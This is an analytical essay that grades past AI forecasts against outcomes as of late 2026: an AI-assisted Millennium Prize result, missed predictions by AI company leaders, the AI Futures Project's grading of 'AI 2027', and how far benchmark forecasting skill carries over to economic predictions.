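The forecasts did not anticipate the Navier–Stokes result. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, published only weeks earlier, described the Millennium problems as far out of reach for AI. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

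The panellists' written reasons help to explain the mistake. Many of those with low forecasts started from the historical record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years would be

1 − e^(−*t*/25)

If AI changed nothing and mathematicians carried on as before, except that AI helped with whatever they solved, the probabilities would be 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. These are almost exactly the median expert's shorter-term forecasts of 10% and 20%. Some panellists argued that the problems required new concepts, which current AI methods couldn't produce. Panellists with high forecasts pointed out that computers can check mathematical answers, and many cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he hoped to solve one of the problems within a year and a half.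 Another company solved that problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, about 20 months after he spoke.

Some forecasts could still turn out right on a technicality. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so if LEAP's organisers wait for the award, they can't count the Navier–Stokes result until late 2028. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had a median date of December 2035, requires the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's involvement might disqualify the Riemann proof. The 223 people who answered Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* did better, giving a 40% chance, but their question was easier because it didn't ask when the problem would be solved.

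### Predictions that came too early

AI company leaders have more often predicted faster progress than occurred. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, four of them as misses. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

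The only correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance. The site is anonymous, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, so one correct prediction in five isn't a fair measure of how often leaders are right.

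Their mistakes also vary greatly in size. According to the Observer (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, said in January 2026 that AI was writing practically all of the company's code. Amodei was therefore nearly right about his own company, though wrong about the industry. Musk was much further off. In October 2026, almost a year after his deadline, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

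Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders said were six months away usually took six to 18 months. In January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. That forecast can soon be checked, but judging by OpenAI's failure rates, he was probably too early again.

Hinton's prediction covered both what AI could do and what hospitals would do. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so the second part was clearly wrong. AI could have matched radiologists at reading scans without replacing them, because radiologists also do other work and hospitals must be willing to rely on the software.

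Driverless vehicles have fallen short of forecasts for similar reasons. *Thousand Authors*, a set of university slides on the AI Impacts surveys, notes that truck driving was the only task whose expected date moved noticeably later between two rounds, while most other dates moved earlier.

Predictions of widespread job losses have also been premature. Murphy and colleagues found in late 2025 that AI's overall effect on employment was still small, although some research suggested that companies were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Observer argues that forecasters overlooked this uneven damage, citing unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. That gap alone doesn't show that AI is the cause, since companies also hire fewer beginners when they worry about the economy.

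### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. Its authors grade it by comparing how long things took with how long they were predicted to take. If something predicted to take 8 months takes 12, progress is moving at two thirds of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that AI progress was about 65% as fast overall as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally raises the estimate to 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concern computing power.

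In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress had been fast in the meantime, but the group had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from no longer counting the SWE-bench mistake. Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

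The scenario did worse on politics and security. In it, the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading company was also protected against top criminal hackers and its own disloyal staff, a standard the group doubts OpenAI or Anthropic has met. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention, measured by a survey asking Americans to name their country's most important problem. These mistakes matter because the scenario's later events depend on how governments respond as well as on what AI can do.

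One important prediction comes due this month. A typical run of the group's original model, at the scenario's speed, projected that the 80% time horizon would reach about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. Naam's comparison implies only about nine hours for the newest models. The gap is nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest rate.

A good grade so far is also little evidence for the scenario's boldest prediction, that AI research will speed itself up until AI surpasses humans, because that prediction hasn't come due. Until 2027 the scenario mostly describes AI improving quickly and companies making more money, which many people with later forecasts also expected. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has the same limitation. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly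 wrong and four as undecided.

### Should good benchmark forecasters be trusted on the economy?

Forecasting benchmark scores well is only weak evidence that someone understands AI's wider effects. The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis did fairly well on benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

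The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link in its tournament and found none. Participants who were most accurate about the near future did not consistently hold any particular view about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Cautious forecasts about jobs and growth have a good record, but they haven't faced a hard test. Almost everyone expected the economy to look ordinary by now, including Todd. Suppose that a cautious economist gave ordinary growth through 2026 a 98% chance and an AI enthusiast gave it 90%. When growth turns out ordinary, a reader should shift the odds in the economist's favour by a factor of only

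0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09

If a sceptic gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem by a certain date and an enthusiast gave it 25%, a solution by that date should shift the odds in the enthusiast's favour by a factor of five. That is good evidence about which of them better understands AI's abilities. It should count for less in judging their economic forecasts, because the enthusiast could be right about mathematics and wrong about how quickly companies change.

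AI companies' sales are also still too small to affect the economy much. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year in July, which would be only about 0.3% of the American economy even if all their customers were American. If this revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 3% by mid-2028, and forecasts of ordinary growth would then be tested much more seriously.

The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. These questions include how many people in wealthy countries are working or looking for work, and how much of the American economy comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
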